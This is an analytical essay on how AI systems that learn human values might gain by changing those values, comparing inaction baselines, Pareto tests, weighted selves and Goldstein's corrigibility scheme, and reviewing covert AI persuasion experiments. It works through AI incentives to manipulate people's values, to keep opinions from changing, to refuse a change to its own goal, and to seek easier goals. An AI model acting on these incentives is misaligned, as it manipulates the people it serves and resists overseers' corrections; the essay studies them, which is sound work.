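Hibbard lets the date move but denies the AI credit for actions that make people easier to please. The AI looks back at an action it took at step i and at everything that has happened since, up to the present step t. Simulated people then score this stretch of history twice, once as they were just before the action, at step i − 1, and once as they were at some later step n. The test uses the difference:

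δ(n) = score by people at step n − score by people at step i − 1

Both scores cover the same history and use the same model of the world, so δ(n) can differ from zero only if the judges have changed. A positive δ(n) means people now like the history more than they would have before the action.

The AI calculates δ(n) for every step from i to t. Hibbard offers three conditions, from which the designers would choose one:

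- Condition 1: δ(n) ≤ 0 for every n. People may not rate the history higher at any later step than they did before the action.
- Condition 2: Σ δ(n) ≤ 0. The average difference may not be positive.
- Condition 3: Σ (n − i + 1) × δ(n) ≤ 0. The first difference counts once, the second twice, the third three times and so on.

If the action meets the chosen condition, its value is the score that people gave at step i − 1. Otherwise its value is 0, the lowest possible.

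If people dislike a change at first and then grow fond of it, the differences over three steps might be −3, 0 and 2. The action fails Condition 1 because the last difference is positive, but passes Condition 2 because the sum is −1. It fails Condition 3 because 1 × (−3) + 2 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 3. If the differences came in reverse order, as when early enthusiasm fades, the third sum would be 2 + 0 − 9 = −7 and the action would pass Condition 3, which weights later differences more heavily.

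Hibbard says Condition 3 requires a line fitted to the differences to slope downwards, but his formula only requires this of a line forced through the origin. Differences of −3, −2 and −1 pass because the formula's sum is −10, even though they rise at every step.

Bob's case shows what the test can and can't detect. Hibbard's scores range from 0 to 1, so Bob's −100, 10 and 100 become 0, 0.55 and 1. The three conditions are the same for the single step the table covers.

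| Bob before the step | AI's action | Score by Bob before | Score by Bob after | Difference | Value under the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shows material | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Original | Does nothing | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Converted | Shows material | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Converted | Does nothing | 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 |

The AI leaves original Bob alone, but he rated the conspiracy material 0 beforehand, so the material would have scored 0 even without the test. The test lowers an action's value only if people liked the prospect beforehand and like it even more afterwards. Both a successful manipulation and a good piano lesson could meet that condition.

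If Bob starts out converted, showing him more material passes the test because it leaves his values unchanged. Doing nothing fails, because he returns to his original state and then rates doing nothing more highly than before. The test attributes every change that follows the AI's action to that action, even if Bob's friends changed his mind. It also detects only increases in a person's rating. If an AI pushes Derek into the life of a poet, he ends up rating that life lower than he did before, so the difference is negative and the AI passes.

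The AI applies the test to its past actions and has to learn from them which future actions would fail. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that the AI would learn this correctly, and suggests that designers may have to settle for an estimate of how likely it is to do so.

### Comparing people with how they would have developed

To separate the AI's influence from that of Bob's friends, we need to know what would have happened to Bob without the AI. Carroll and colleagues define a person's natural reward evolution as the probability of each possible sequence of states of mind if the AI always does nothing:

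P(θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1} | the AI does nothing)

This is the inaction baseline. By the paper's definition, an AI influences someone if its behaviour changes these probabilities. Under natural evolution, original Bob stays as he is, and converted Bob returns to his original state after one step.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses a baseline of this kind to stop agents from manipulating updates to their goals. The agent maximises

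Σ R(S_t; Θ̃_t)

S_t is the actual state of the world at step t. Θ̃_t is the reward function the agent would have had at that step if it had followed a fixed "safe" policy from the start. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have corrected its reward function to favour diamonds, so it collects diamonds. It gains nothing by changing its actual reward function, because its score is calculated with the hypothetical one.

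The same idea would help in the town example, where people now prefer to preserve the old centre but next year will prefer to rebuild it. The AI would score next year's plan by the values people would have had next year without its interference, so it would rebuild. A campaign to keep people attached to the old centre, or to make them like the new one even more, would lose the AI a point and leave those hypothetical values unchanged. The AI can also prepare for next year's values, which an agent that ignores changes to its goal cannot do.

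This method requires the AI to predict what people would have come to want in a world that never existed. It can learn to do this only if people's values respond to events in the same way in that world as in the real one. The AI may also have a reason to learn more about these hypothetical values in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating people. And it may ignore real changes that would not have happened under the safe policy. Suppose a woman asks an AI for help with a birthday card, discovers that she loves to paint, and comes to care about painting more than about her career. If she would never have started painting without the AI, it will go on promoting her career.

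Carroll and colleagues analyse a similar objective for human values, which they call natural shifts reward:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | the AI does nothing) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The AI scores each step by the values the person would probably have had at that step without it. If Bob starts with his original values, the AI does nothing. If he starts out converted, the AI scores the first step by his converted values, so it shows him one more piece of conspiracy material and then stops. This avoids the lock-in that occurs when the AI scores every step by his initial values.

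Using natural values doesn't help Derek, though. Without the AI, he would never become a poet and would keep his ambition to be one, so an AI judged by his natural values would make him a poet. To prevent this, Carroll and colleagues consider forbidding influence altogether. Their constrained objective scores each step by the person's actual values at that step, but permits only behaviour that keeps the probabilities of the person's states of mind the same as they would be without the AI. Such an AI may not make Derek a poet or convert Bob. If Bob has a 30 percent chance of becoming a conspiracy theorist on his own, the AI may not reduce that chance either.

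### Requiring every version of a person to agree

Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that permits some influence. A plan π passes their Pareto test if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every reachable θ

EU_θ is the expected total score by the values the person has in state θ, and a state is reachable if the AI's behaviour could bring it about. Every version of the person can therefore veto a plan. Among the plans that no version vetoes, the AI must choose one that cannot be improved for one version without making it worse for another.

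Suppose a woman scores a year without language lessons at 10 and a year with them at 12, and that after learning the language she would score the same two years at 3 and 40. If these are the only two states she can reach, the lessons pass the test, although they change what she values. The test never compares her earlier scores with her later ones, so the lessons would still pass if we subtracted 1,000 from both later scores.

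Converted Bob gains from the conspiracy material, but original Bob prefers inaction and vetoes the material, so only inaction passes. The next table shows what the AI should do under each of the three objectives in Carroll and colleagues' five examples, which include the clickbait reader and the man who drinks too little water. The clickbait reader's column assumes that the AI plans no more than two steps ahead.

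| Objective | Bob | Diana | Derek | Reader | Man who drinks too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | Do nothing | Do nothing | Make him a poet | Serve clickbait | Make him anxious about dehydration |
| Constrained | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Serve ordinary news | Do nothing |
| Pareto test | Do nothing | Do nothing | Do nothing | Serve ordinary news | Make him anxious about dehydration |

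Ordinary news counts as inaction in the reader's case, so the constrained objective recommends inaction in all five examples, and the Pareto test recommends it in four. Carroll and colleagues see this caution as the main drawback of both. They write that if only inaction passes, designers may want to reconsider whether to build the system.

The only kind of influence the Pareto test permits here is making the man anxious, which is not reassuring. Both the calm and the anxious versions of him would rather he drank more, so neither objects. Each version judges the plans from its own fixed state of mind, and neither evaluates the change from calm to anxious.

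The veto also becomes stricter as AI becomes more persuasive. If the AI could turn someone into a fanatic who hated language lessons, the fanatic would be a reachable version of that person and could veto the lessons, even if the AI never intended to make that change.

### What counts as doing nothing

Inaction is easy to define for Bob, because the AI can show him nothing, but a news service has to show its readers something. Carroll and colleagues chose ordinary news as the default because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would probably show it, and they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

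The choice of what counts as inaction can determine the result, even when the payoffs are the same. Suppose an AI has shown Bob conspiracy material every day for a year. If inaction means stopping, he returns to his original state, and under all three objectives the AI should stop after at most one more step. If inaction means carrying on as usual, he remains a conspiracy theorist, and under all three objectives the AI should carry on. Under the Pareto test, for example, converted Bob vetoes any change to the daily routine.

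Designers also have to choose when the inaction begins. If it begins today, the baseline treats people's present values as their natural starting point, including any changes the AI has already caused. People who rely on the AI for reminders to take their medicine would also suffer if it suddenly stopped, so a harmful plan could pass the Pareto test merely because it was better than stopping. If the inaction begins before the AI's launch, the AI has to work out what people would be like after years without it, which gets harder every year because jobs, schools and friendships would all have developed differently.

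A baseline that leaves out one AI still includes the influence of all the others. If two companies' chatbots influence the same person, the baseline for each includes the other's influence as part of that person's natural development.

People can change for the worse without any AI involved. Suppose original Bob has a probability p of becoming a conspiracy theorist by next year through his friends. Under natural shifts reward, showing him the material next year scores −100 × (1 − p) + 100 × p, and doing nothing scores 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p. Showing him the material scores higher once p exceeds about 35 percent. The AI would then show it to him even if he had resisted his friends. Carroll and colleagues accept that using natural development as the standard means giving up on AI that helps people develop better than they would naturally. They still find the baseline useful for theory, and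 advise particular caution wherever it is hard to define.

### What experiments can measure

Experimenters can create a baseline by withholding the AI's influence from a randomly chosen group and comparing that group with the people who receive it. The two groups are alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them shows the influence's average effect. The comparison can't show whether a particular person would have changed anyway.

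Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Compared with using the unmodified chatbot alone, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21. Because every group used a chatbot, the experiment doesn't show how ordinary chatbots affect people.

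Open conversations also had large effects in Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The researchers asked people how much they agreed with a British policy position, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI moved them about 13 points further and elite competitive debaters moved them about 8 points further. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

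Most of this influence faded. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the participants in September 2026. Among those who rated their opinions again five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

Whether an AI's influence fades matters a great deal if the AI talks to someone for years. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the covert effect was 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If every eight weeks added that much and none of it faded, the total after ten years would be about 2.2 standard deviations, which is very large. If each addition faded at a steady rate that matched Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, the total would level off at about 0.11. This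 is a rough calculation from two different experiments, and nobody has run one that lasts ten years.

Opinions about policy and donations to charity are not basic values. They can change because people's beliefs change, and Hackenburg and colleagues' evidence suggests that much of the AI's influence worked this way. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. These experiments show that AI can change what people say and do, but not that it can change what they ultimately care about.

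There is also little sign of such effects outside experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that persuasion this powerful should already be visible, since any campaign or intelligence agency could use it, and finds no evidence of it. But slow influence on a whole population would be hard to see. If nearly everyone talks to similar chatbots, there is no comparable group left to show how people would have developed without them.

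### Which influence is legitimate

Even a perfect baseline would only measure how much an AI had changed someone, and the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it was acceptable. In Velez and colleagues' experiment, the open conversation moved people about ten times as far as the covert campaign. A limit on the size of an AI's influence would forbid the conversation before the campaign, though most people would probably object more to the campaign.

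Carroll and colleagues point out that Bob's and Diana's numbers are identical, so no rule that uses only the numbers can make the AI nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. The same structure could describe a teacher who gets a student interested in history or a cult that recruits the student. Adding what the model leaves out, such as whether the AI lied, might distinguish the cases, but Carroll and colleagues argue that designers can't realistically identify everything relevant and get people to score it. They cite the researcher Nora Ammann's work on legitimate value change and note that philosophers still disagree about which changes are legitimate.

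One way to tell these changes apart is to look at how they came about. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny by deceiving them. By this standard, it is acceptable for a teacher who presents evidence and welcomes objections to change a student's values a great deal, but not for an AI to change Bob's values even slightly by hiding evidence from him.

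But people may be given reasons without being able to check them. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People who were given a higher proportion of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had lied or made things up. The AI's replies averaged nearly 300 words and arrived in under a second, so people may have had little chance to question them.

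Another possible test is whether the influence survives disclosure. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed that the chatbot was meant to persuade them and showed its exact instructions. The card reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 British policy issues, while a label had little effect. This suggests that some of the chatbot's influence depended on people not knowing its purpose. That influence wasn't necessarily illegitimate, because people may dismiss a good argument when they distrust its source. The researchers had also chosen issues on which AI was already known to be persuasive.

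Asking people afterwards whether they changed their own minds is less reliable. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), which tested chatbots that framed policy arguments in terms of users' values, warns that people may mistake a chatbot's arguments for their own clarified views. They would then sincerely report that they had changed their own minds when the AI had caused the change.

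Designers could try to build a standard of legitimacy into the baseline. For an AI that talks to people, the safe policy in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* could be to answer questions honestly and say openly when it is trying to persuade, rather than to do nothing. The AI would then score outcomes by the values people would have reached with an honest adviser. The student's love of history and the painter's new vocation could count, but Bob's conversion would not if an honest adviser would never have brought it about. The designers would first have to decide what counts as honest advice, though, and later generations might disagree with their decision.

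## Whether today's values should decide the future

Even if designers built an AI that never gained by influencing anyone's values, they would still have to choose whose values it should follow when its decisions affect people in 2126. They can study an AI's incentives by calculating which actions score best, but they can't use that calculation to decide whose scores ought to count.

### The case for present authority

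Only the people alive when an AI takes over important decisions can agree to hand those decisions over. Nobody can consult the people of 2126, and who they are will partly depend on what the AI does. On this view, today's values should guide the AI because they belong to the people giving up power, whether or not those values are wise.

Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, uses an example to help explain why authority might not depend on wisdom. A patient declines a treatment she needs because she is afraid of the pain. An AI that tries to satisfy her preferences over her whole future might conclude that she really wants the treatment and manipulate her into having it. Wright, following Immanuel Kant, thinks the AI should first respect her refusal and then help her with her fear. Otherwise it treats her ability to choose as a mere means to a better result.

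This defends people's right to decide more than it defends the current-utility rule. An AI that follows the rule might also override the patient, just as Alice's assistant refused to order her burger. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) separates what is best for a person from what others may force on her. He thinks every part of her life counts equally in judging what would be best for her, but that imposing the best outcome against her present wishes may still be wrong.

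Another argument for present values is that the decision being judged may itself produce the later ones. A nudge is a change in how options are presented that steers people towards one of them. One test of a nudge is whether the person judges it legitimate afterwards. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew discusses an objection to this test by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. If the nudge leads someone into an experience that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge only because her values changed, and her approval would then be poor evidence in its favour.

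Values can also change to fit bad circumstances. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if someone has it because better options seemed out of reach, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't get are sour. If an AI kept people poor, they might eventually come to sincerely want very little. But today's values can be adaptive too. A woman who was never allowed to go to school may say now that she has no interest in education. Adaptive preferences are therefore a reason to distrust values that the AI itself has produced, but not to trust the people of 2026 over the people of 2050 in general. The values of 2026 are safer only to the extent that AI had not yet shaped them.

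It is also hard to prefer later values from a neutral standpoint. A programmer who tells an AI to follow future people's values does so because she now thinks this is fair. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* compares judging what is right to counting apples on a table. If a pill changed how many apples someone thought were there, the actual number would stay the same. By the same reasoning, a pill that made murder seem acceptable to someone would not make murder right, and her approval afterwards would not be a good reason to take it.

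But people can be wrong about what is right, just as they can miscount apples. On this account, what is right depends on where a person's present outlook would lead if she knew more and considered more arguments, and she may be wrong about that today. The comparison with counting gives people a reason to reject values that a pill or an AI has put into them, but not to treat their current opinions as final.

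### The argument from past error

Hibbard wants the evaluation date to move because nobody today would want to live by the prejudices of past centuries. Arbital similarly argues that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence, they might have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle. Liberal democrats might make the same kind of mistake if they defined their values today and were stuck with that definition a million years later.

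It is harder to say what the Greeks should have done instead. They couldn't have told the machine to do whatever is right, because a program needs a question it can compute. If they had at least noticed that people sometimes change their minds, they could have told the machine to go by what they would think after learning more, which is the idea behind extrapolated volition. Or they could have let the evaluation date move so that later generations could correct them.

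Some of the Greeks' errors would have mattered less than the example suggests. People have often defended slavery and the subjection of women with false claims about what slaves and women were like. An AI that combined the Greeks' values with accurate beliefs would have rejected policies that rested only on such claims, even if its values were fixed at that time. The argument from past error applies fully to values the Greeks would have kept after correcting every factual mistake, and it is unclear how many such values they had.

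Another problem is that our disapproval of past values doesn't show that ours are better. Even if values changed at random, each generation would think its values were better than its ancestors', because it would judge both by its own. The Greeks might see our values as a decline. To show that later values are better, we need evidence about how they changed, such as that people learned more or began to listen to those they had ignored. Such evidence supports only the changes that came about in this way.

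The same difficulty arises within a single life. Bricker (2014), in *Prudence*, describes a man who achieves all the goals he set himself in his youth. In old age he looks back with disgust and thinks he wasted his youth on vain pursuits. He lived prudently by his early values but not by his late ones. The old man's greater experience may be a reason to side with him, but people's judgement can also get worse with age. Parfit's example is that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works.

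Parfit argues that someone who expects to grow wiser can still act on her present values. If she can predict a particular change of mind and believes it will be an improvement, she has in effect already changed her mind. But the Greeks couldn't have predicted which of their values we would reject, only suspected that some were mistaken. People with such a suspicion have no new values to act on, but they do have a good reason to avoid irreversible decisions. An AI that judges decisions by what people value on a fixed date would take this suspicion into account only if people on that date felt it strongly enough to affect their scores.

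### Why the present should be special

Parfit compares two theories of what a person has reason to do. On the Self-interest Theory, she should do what is best for herself over her whole life, giving every period equal weight. On the Present-aim Theory, she should do what would best fulfil the desires she has now. *Parfit's P* describes the second as a class of theories, of which Parfit prefers the critical version. In this version, some desires can be irrational, and irrational desires are given no weight.

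Parfit objects that the Self-interest Theory treats "I" and "now" differently. Under the theory, a person may ignore other people's desires because they aren't hers, but she may not ignore her own future desires on the grounds that she doesn't have them now. He thinks that if it can matter who has a desire, it can also matter when they have it, and that if neither matters, she should give equal weight to everyone's desires at every time.

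When applied to a whole population, the current-utility rule gives equal weight to everyone alive today but none to the people who come after them. Its defenders need to explain why the AI may favour the living over the unborn if it may not favour one living person over another. They can answer that only living people can be consulted. That explains why the living have to make the decision, but not why the decision should serve only their values.

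Parfit's discussion of past desires makes a fixed date look worse. He imagines that for fifty years he wants above all to help save Venice, and pays regularly into a fund to do so. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about the city. If he should give equal weight to all the desires of his life, and desires count for more the longer they last, he may have to go on paying even though he doesn't want to and never will again. Parfit also gives a true example. From the age of 7 to 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet, and he wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He never came to think that poetry mattered less, but most people would find it hard to believe that his old desire gave him a strong reason to write poems now.

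By 2050, the values of 2026 will be past desires. An AI tied to the values of a fixed date would go on serving them even where the people who once held them had lost interest, and would give those people's new desires no weight. The wishes of the dead are a harder case. Suppose someone works for fifty years to save Venice and the city is destroyed after his death. Parfit thinks we could defend saying either that this makes his life go less well or that it doesn't. But even if we owe something to the dead, we don't usually let their wishes settle every question for the living.

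Someone who follows the Present-aim Theory throughout her life acts in 2026 on her aims of 2026, and in 2050 on her aims of 2050. This is close to the moving-date version and has the instability Dai found there, because her present aims may give her a reason to bind her future self. Parfit argues that giving equal weight to her present values and to later ones she now finds contemptible would be irrational, and may not even be logically possible.

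He sees the appeal of a sceptical reply, though. It seems arrogant to assume that the best values happen to be the ones I hold now. But if I take that thought seriously, I should give weight to the values of everyone who seems as likely to be right as I am, as well as those of my future self. For an AI, this would mean giving weight to the values of thoughtful people from every period, including those not yet born.

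### What the unborn get

In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Dai objects that using the values people hold on a fixed date would let those alive at an arbitrary moment shape the future of the universe. That moment might depend on something as trivial as a company's launch schedule. Dai adds that a utilitarian, who wants everyone's interests to count, would probably not accept this.

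Several readers replied that people today already care about future people. How much this helps depends on how strongly they care. Suppose a generation can either use up a resource or save it. Using it is worth 10 points to that generation and 2 to its successors, while saving it is worth 4 to that generation and 10 to its successors. If present people value a point for their successors at k points of their own, using the resource scores 10 + 2k and saving it scores 4 + 10k. The AI saves it only if k is above 0.75.

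Caring about future people is also different from letting them decide. An ancient Greek father might have loved his descendants and wanted each of them to die gloriously in battle. An AI that acted on his concern for them would have promoted a death that most of them would have hated.

The current-utility rule ignores what Hare calls then-for-then preferences, meaning what people will want at a later time for that time, unless people today want the AI to respect them. Under Hare's own principle of prudence, a person should give priority to satisfying her now-for-now and then-for-then preferences, which leaves out her present wishes about her future. Applied across generations, this principle seems the most generous to later people, since it would let the people of 2126 decide about 2126. But like real-time reward, it adds up what people want at each moment for that moment, so the AI can gain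 by choosing what later people will want. Real-time reward gave the AI a reason to convert Bob in this way.

Under a fixed date, someone born after the launch never gets a say, even at eighty. Those who were children at the launch are hardly better off, because Hibbard's design asks simulated parents or guardians to score futures for those too young to do it themselves. If the date never moved, the AI would still be using a mother's answers when her daughter was sixty.

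If the date moved, the daughter would speak for herself once she was old enough, and people born later could join the list. But they would have no say in what the AI did before they joined, such as using up a resource or deciding which people would exist. An AI that counts everyone who will ever live gives them a say in advance, but it can then choose to create people who are easy to please.

Dai considers a more radical approach by the economist Robin Hanson, which is meant to count past people, future people and people who could exist but never will. This would remove the advantage of creating easily satisfied people, if they counted equally whether or not the AI created them. But it is unclear how to weight them. Every logically possible set of preferences has an exact opposite, so if all of them counted equally, they would cancel out. One reader suggested that the preferences of existing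 people could break the tie by settling which new people to create, but that would again give a special role to whoever is alive at the time.

### Giving every self a weight

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise between present and later values. He explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he developed it while deciding whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might favour staying childless, while his values as a parent might favour having the child. He argues that he should think of himself as a group of selves with different values and decide on behalf of the whole group. He scores each possible outcome by a weighted average of the utilities he assigns to it at different times.

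An AI could use the same method in the town example, where people rate preserving the old centre (plan A) at 10 now and 2 next year, and rebuilding it (plan B) at 0 now and 10 next year. If w is the weight on present values, the two plans score

A: 10w + 2(1 − w)

B: 0w + 10(1 − w)

A wins if w is above four ninths, or about 44 percent. The next table compares present-only scoring (w = 1) with equal weights (w = 0.5) and includes the two publicity campaigns described earlier, each of which subtracts 1 point. The AI can carry out any of these plans without opposition.

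| AI's plan | Present people's rating | Next year's rating | Present-only score | Equal-weights score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build A | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Build B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Promote B, then build it | 0 | 15 | −1 | 6.5 |
| Keep people attached to A, then build it | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Without the campaigns, both methods choose A. But under equal weights, the AI scores higher by promoting B than by leaving people's opinions alone, and higher still by preventing those opinions from changing. The average is highest when present and later people agree, and the AI can produce agreement by keeping later people as they are now. Under present-only scoring, each campaign loses a point and gains nothing.

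Limiting scores would remove only one of these incentives. If nobody could rate a plan above 10, the AI would gain nothing by promoting B, but it would still score 9 by keeping people attached to A.

Pettigrew worries about a similar result in his own theory. With equal weights, it might imply that someone should choose whichever career would best mould her values to fit it. He therefore gives less weight to selves whose values are further from her present ones. If next year's people in the town counted for only a fifth because they had changed so much, A would score 8.4 without a campaign and B only 2. Promoting B would no longer be worthwhile, since it would score 0.2 × 15 − 1 = 2. But preserving people's attachment to A would still score 9, so the AI would still campaign against change. The more the method discounts unfamiliar values, the closer it comes to the current-utility rule, and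 the less it helps later generations who see things differently.

### An AI that averages over its own future goals

In a draft paper, *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI*, Goldstein uses Pettigrew's method for a different purpose. He wants an AI to accept changes to its own goal, so he has it average over the utility functions it might have. In his example, an AI has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 point to it. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more, for a total of 1,000. If it lets people change its goal, it will make 500 staples instead, each worth 10 points under the new goal.

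The AI refuses the switch if it considers only its present goal, because the switch then scores 500. It accepts if it weights its present and new goals equally, because the switch then scores (500 + 5,000)/2 = 2,750. Goldstein assumes that the AI will give its old goal no weight after the switch. If it still gave that goal some weight, there would always be a limit to how far people could change the AI.

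The AI in this example accepts the new goal because staples are worth so many points. If a staple were worth only 1 point, switching would score (500 + 500)/2 = 500, and the AI would refuse a correction that people might need just as badly. Switching and keeping the old goal score the same when a staple is worth 3 points. Goldstein acknowledges that people would have to offer goals that are easier to score highly on, which he calls sweetening, and that the AI would have to trust them to keep their word.

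This gives the AI a reason to seek sweeter goals. It could spend its time arranging to get 10 points for each paperclip, or manipulate people into changing its goal. Goldstein suggests two remedies, the first of which is to put less weight on sweeter goals. Making the AI exactly indifferent to the switch requires giving its present goal a weight of 8/9 when a staple is worth 10 points, and 98/99 when a staple is worth 100. But an AI that is exactly indifferent has no reason to accept the correction either, and would refuse if accepting had any downside.

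The second remedy is to judge actions that take a lot of effort by the present goal alone. Accepting a new goal when people offer it takes little effort, but manipulating them into offering it takes a lot. Goldstein acknowledges that the AI might still take many small, easy actions that each make a more attractive goal slightly more likely. This loophole would be even more serious if designers applied the idea to human values, because an AI that already talks to millions of people could influence what they want through its ordinary replies, with little extra effort.

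### If technology can rewrite what people want

So far, human biology has limited how much people's values can change. Upbringing and culture affect what people want to eat and whom they admire, but nearly everyone gets hungry and cares what others think. Genetic engineering, drugs and brain implants might remove these limits. This would be a problem for value learning, in which an AI works out what people want and pursues it. The AI could help change people's values to almost anything, so an instruction to do what people value would no longer rule out much.

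This could happen without anyone being deceived. Suppose each generation chooses to alter its children's values so that they share 95 percent of their parents' values, and no lost value returns. After fifty generations, only about 8 percent of the original values would remain. Every generation might have approved of the change it made, but the first would have been appalled by the result. A moving-date AI would help with each step and find each new population satisfied.

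Changes of this kind can also remove the people who would object. Suppose psychopathy turned out to be mostly genetic, and a large majority asked an AI to edit it out of future children. The few percent of people with the condition might vote against this and lose. Once they had died, the AI would find almost no one who disagreed. Many people would welcome that outcome, but a majority could use the same procedure to get rid of any inherited trait that leads a minority to want something different.

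Using people's values from a fixed date would give the AI a stable target, but people would have formed those values before they knew much about the options. Few people in 2026 have thought carefully about merging minds with machines or redesigning their children's emotions. Designers might instead let the date move and penalise changes in values. A penalty on how fast values change would only delay the drift. A penalty on their distance from the values of 2026 could stop it, but would give the people of 2026 a permanent partial veto over their descendants.

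Designers could also fix a few limits, such as forbidding the AI to make people incapable of changing their minds, and leave everything else to later generations. Someone alive at the launch would still have to choose those limits, and would get only one attempt unless the AI accepted corrections to its basic goal.

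## When present people are inconsistent or cannot judge an outcome

To calculate V_now, an AI needs a number for U_now(w), the score of a whole future w under people's present values. Real people may have no such number, because their answers conflict and an AI could bring about futures that nobody alive has experienced.

### What people's answers and choices reveal

Asking people is an unreliable way to learn how much they value an outcome. In the photograph experiment that Hibbard cites, many men gave reasons for choosing a photograph they had turned down. An AI that learned from those reasons would have learned the wrong preference. Preferences between two strangers' faces are probably weak, so people may be less confused about their health or their children. But the experiment shows that people can invent reasons afterwards and believe them.

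An AI can watch what people choose instead. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the model that researchers most often use for this. It assumes that people tend to choose what they value most but make random mistakes:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × EU(c))

P(c) is the probability that someone chooses option c, EU(c) is its expected utility to her, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. Suppose she chooses tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. The model fits this equally well if tea is worth 1 point more to her and β is 1, if tea is worth half a point more and β is 2, or if coffee is worth 1 point more and β is −1. In the last case she prefers coffee but usually chooses tea.

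Her choices alone can't rule this out, absurd as it sounds. Favouring simpler explanations doesn't rule it out either, according to a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite. An AI therefore has to start with assumptions about how people go wrong. Real mistakes aren't random. For example, people give losses more weight than equal gains and misjudge very small probabilities.

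Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that people have a complete utility function for an AI to find. They think people construct preferences from their reasons and values, and that some of these values may have no common measure. A utility function gives every outcome a single number, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equal.

Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of someone choosing between becoming a physician, which would let her help others, and becoming a philosopher, which would let her pursue truth. She may think neither career is better without being indifferent between them. If she valued both careers exactly equally, an extra £100 a year for physicians should make her choose medicine, but many people in her position would still be undecided. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par".

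Chang thinks that when two options are on a par, a person can commit to one and so give herself a new reason to prefer it. Afterwards, she behaves as if she had always preferred it. Someone who commits to tennis over football will keep choosing tennis, while someone who drifts into tennis without committing may play football next time and will look indifferent. An AI would infer from either record a ranking that didn't exist when the person first chose, and V_now would treat that ranking like any other.

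An AI could avoid this false precision by giving each outcome a range of scores instead of one number, one of the alternatives Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list. Suppose a quiet future scores between 40 and 60, and an adventurous one between 45 and 55. The AI can reject a third future that scores at most 30, but it can't choose between the other two. Villiger suggests that an AI flag likely cases of parity, such as choices between different kinds of value where neither dominates, so that people can commit to an option themselves. This works better for choosing a career than for choosing a society's future, because people may commit to different options, and how the AI presents the options may affect which they choose.

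### Outcomes nobody has experienced

People may also be unable to score an outcome because they don't know what it would be like. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't know how much she would value being a parent, and that becoming one may change what she values. Villiger concludes that an AI couldn't solve this problem by predicting how much she would value it.

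One obstacle is that other people's scores don't translate directly into hers. Suppose a friend gives an ordinary year 50 and a year as a parent 80, while she gives an ordinary year 5. Each scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, so the friend's 80 might correspond to 6 on her scale or to 35. A second point of comparison would let us convert between the scales. If a year of illness scores 20 for the friend and 2 for her, 30 points on the friend's scale equal 3 on hers, so parenthood would score 8 on her scale. But this assumes that an ordinary year and a year of illness each matter equally to both women, and Villiger thinks such fixed points don't seem to exist.

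An AI could also study the person herself. Bioethicists have proposed software that would read a patient's emails and posts to predict which treatment the patient would choose. Similar software might predict how much someone would value being a parent by counting the baby videos she watches. That works only if people who watch more baby videos usually value parenthood more, and the evidence for this comes from other people. Villiger concludes that the prediction would reflect either other people's experience of parenthood or the person's own values about something else.

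Predictions based on other people's experience can be accurate, and people often sensibly rely on them. A lack of such experience is a bigger problem for the current-utility rule. Millions of parents can describe parenthood, but if an AI could offer everyone the first implant for sharing thoughts directly, it would have no one's experience to generalise from. Even a perfect forecast would not settle how much weight to give the values people would have after getting the implant. The rule gives those values no weight, so it relies entirely on the values of people who have never had an implant.

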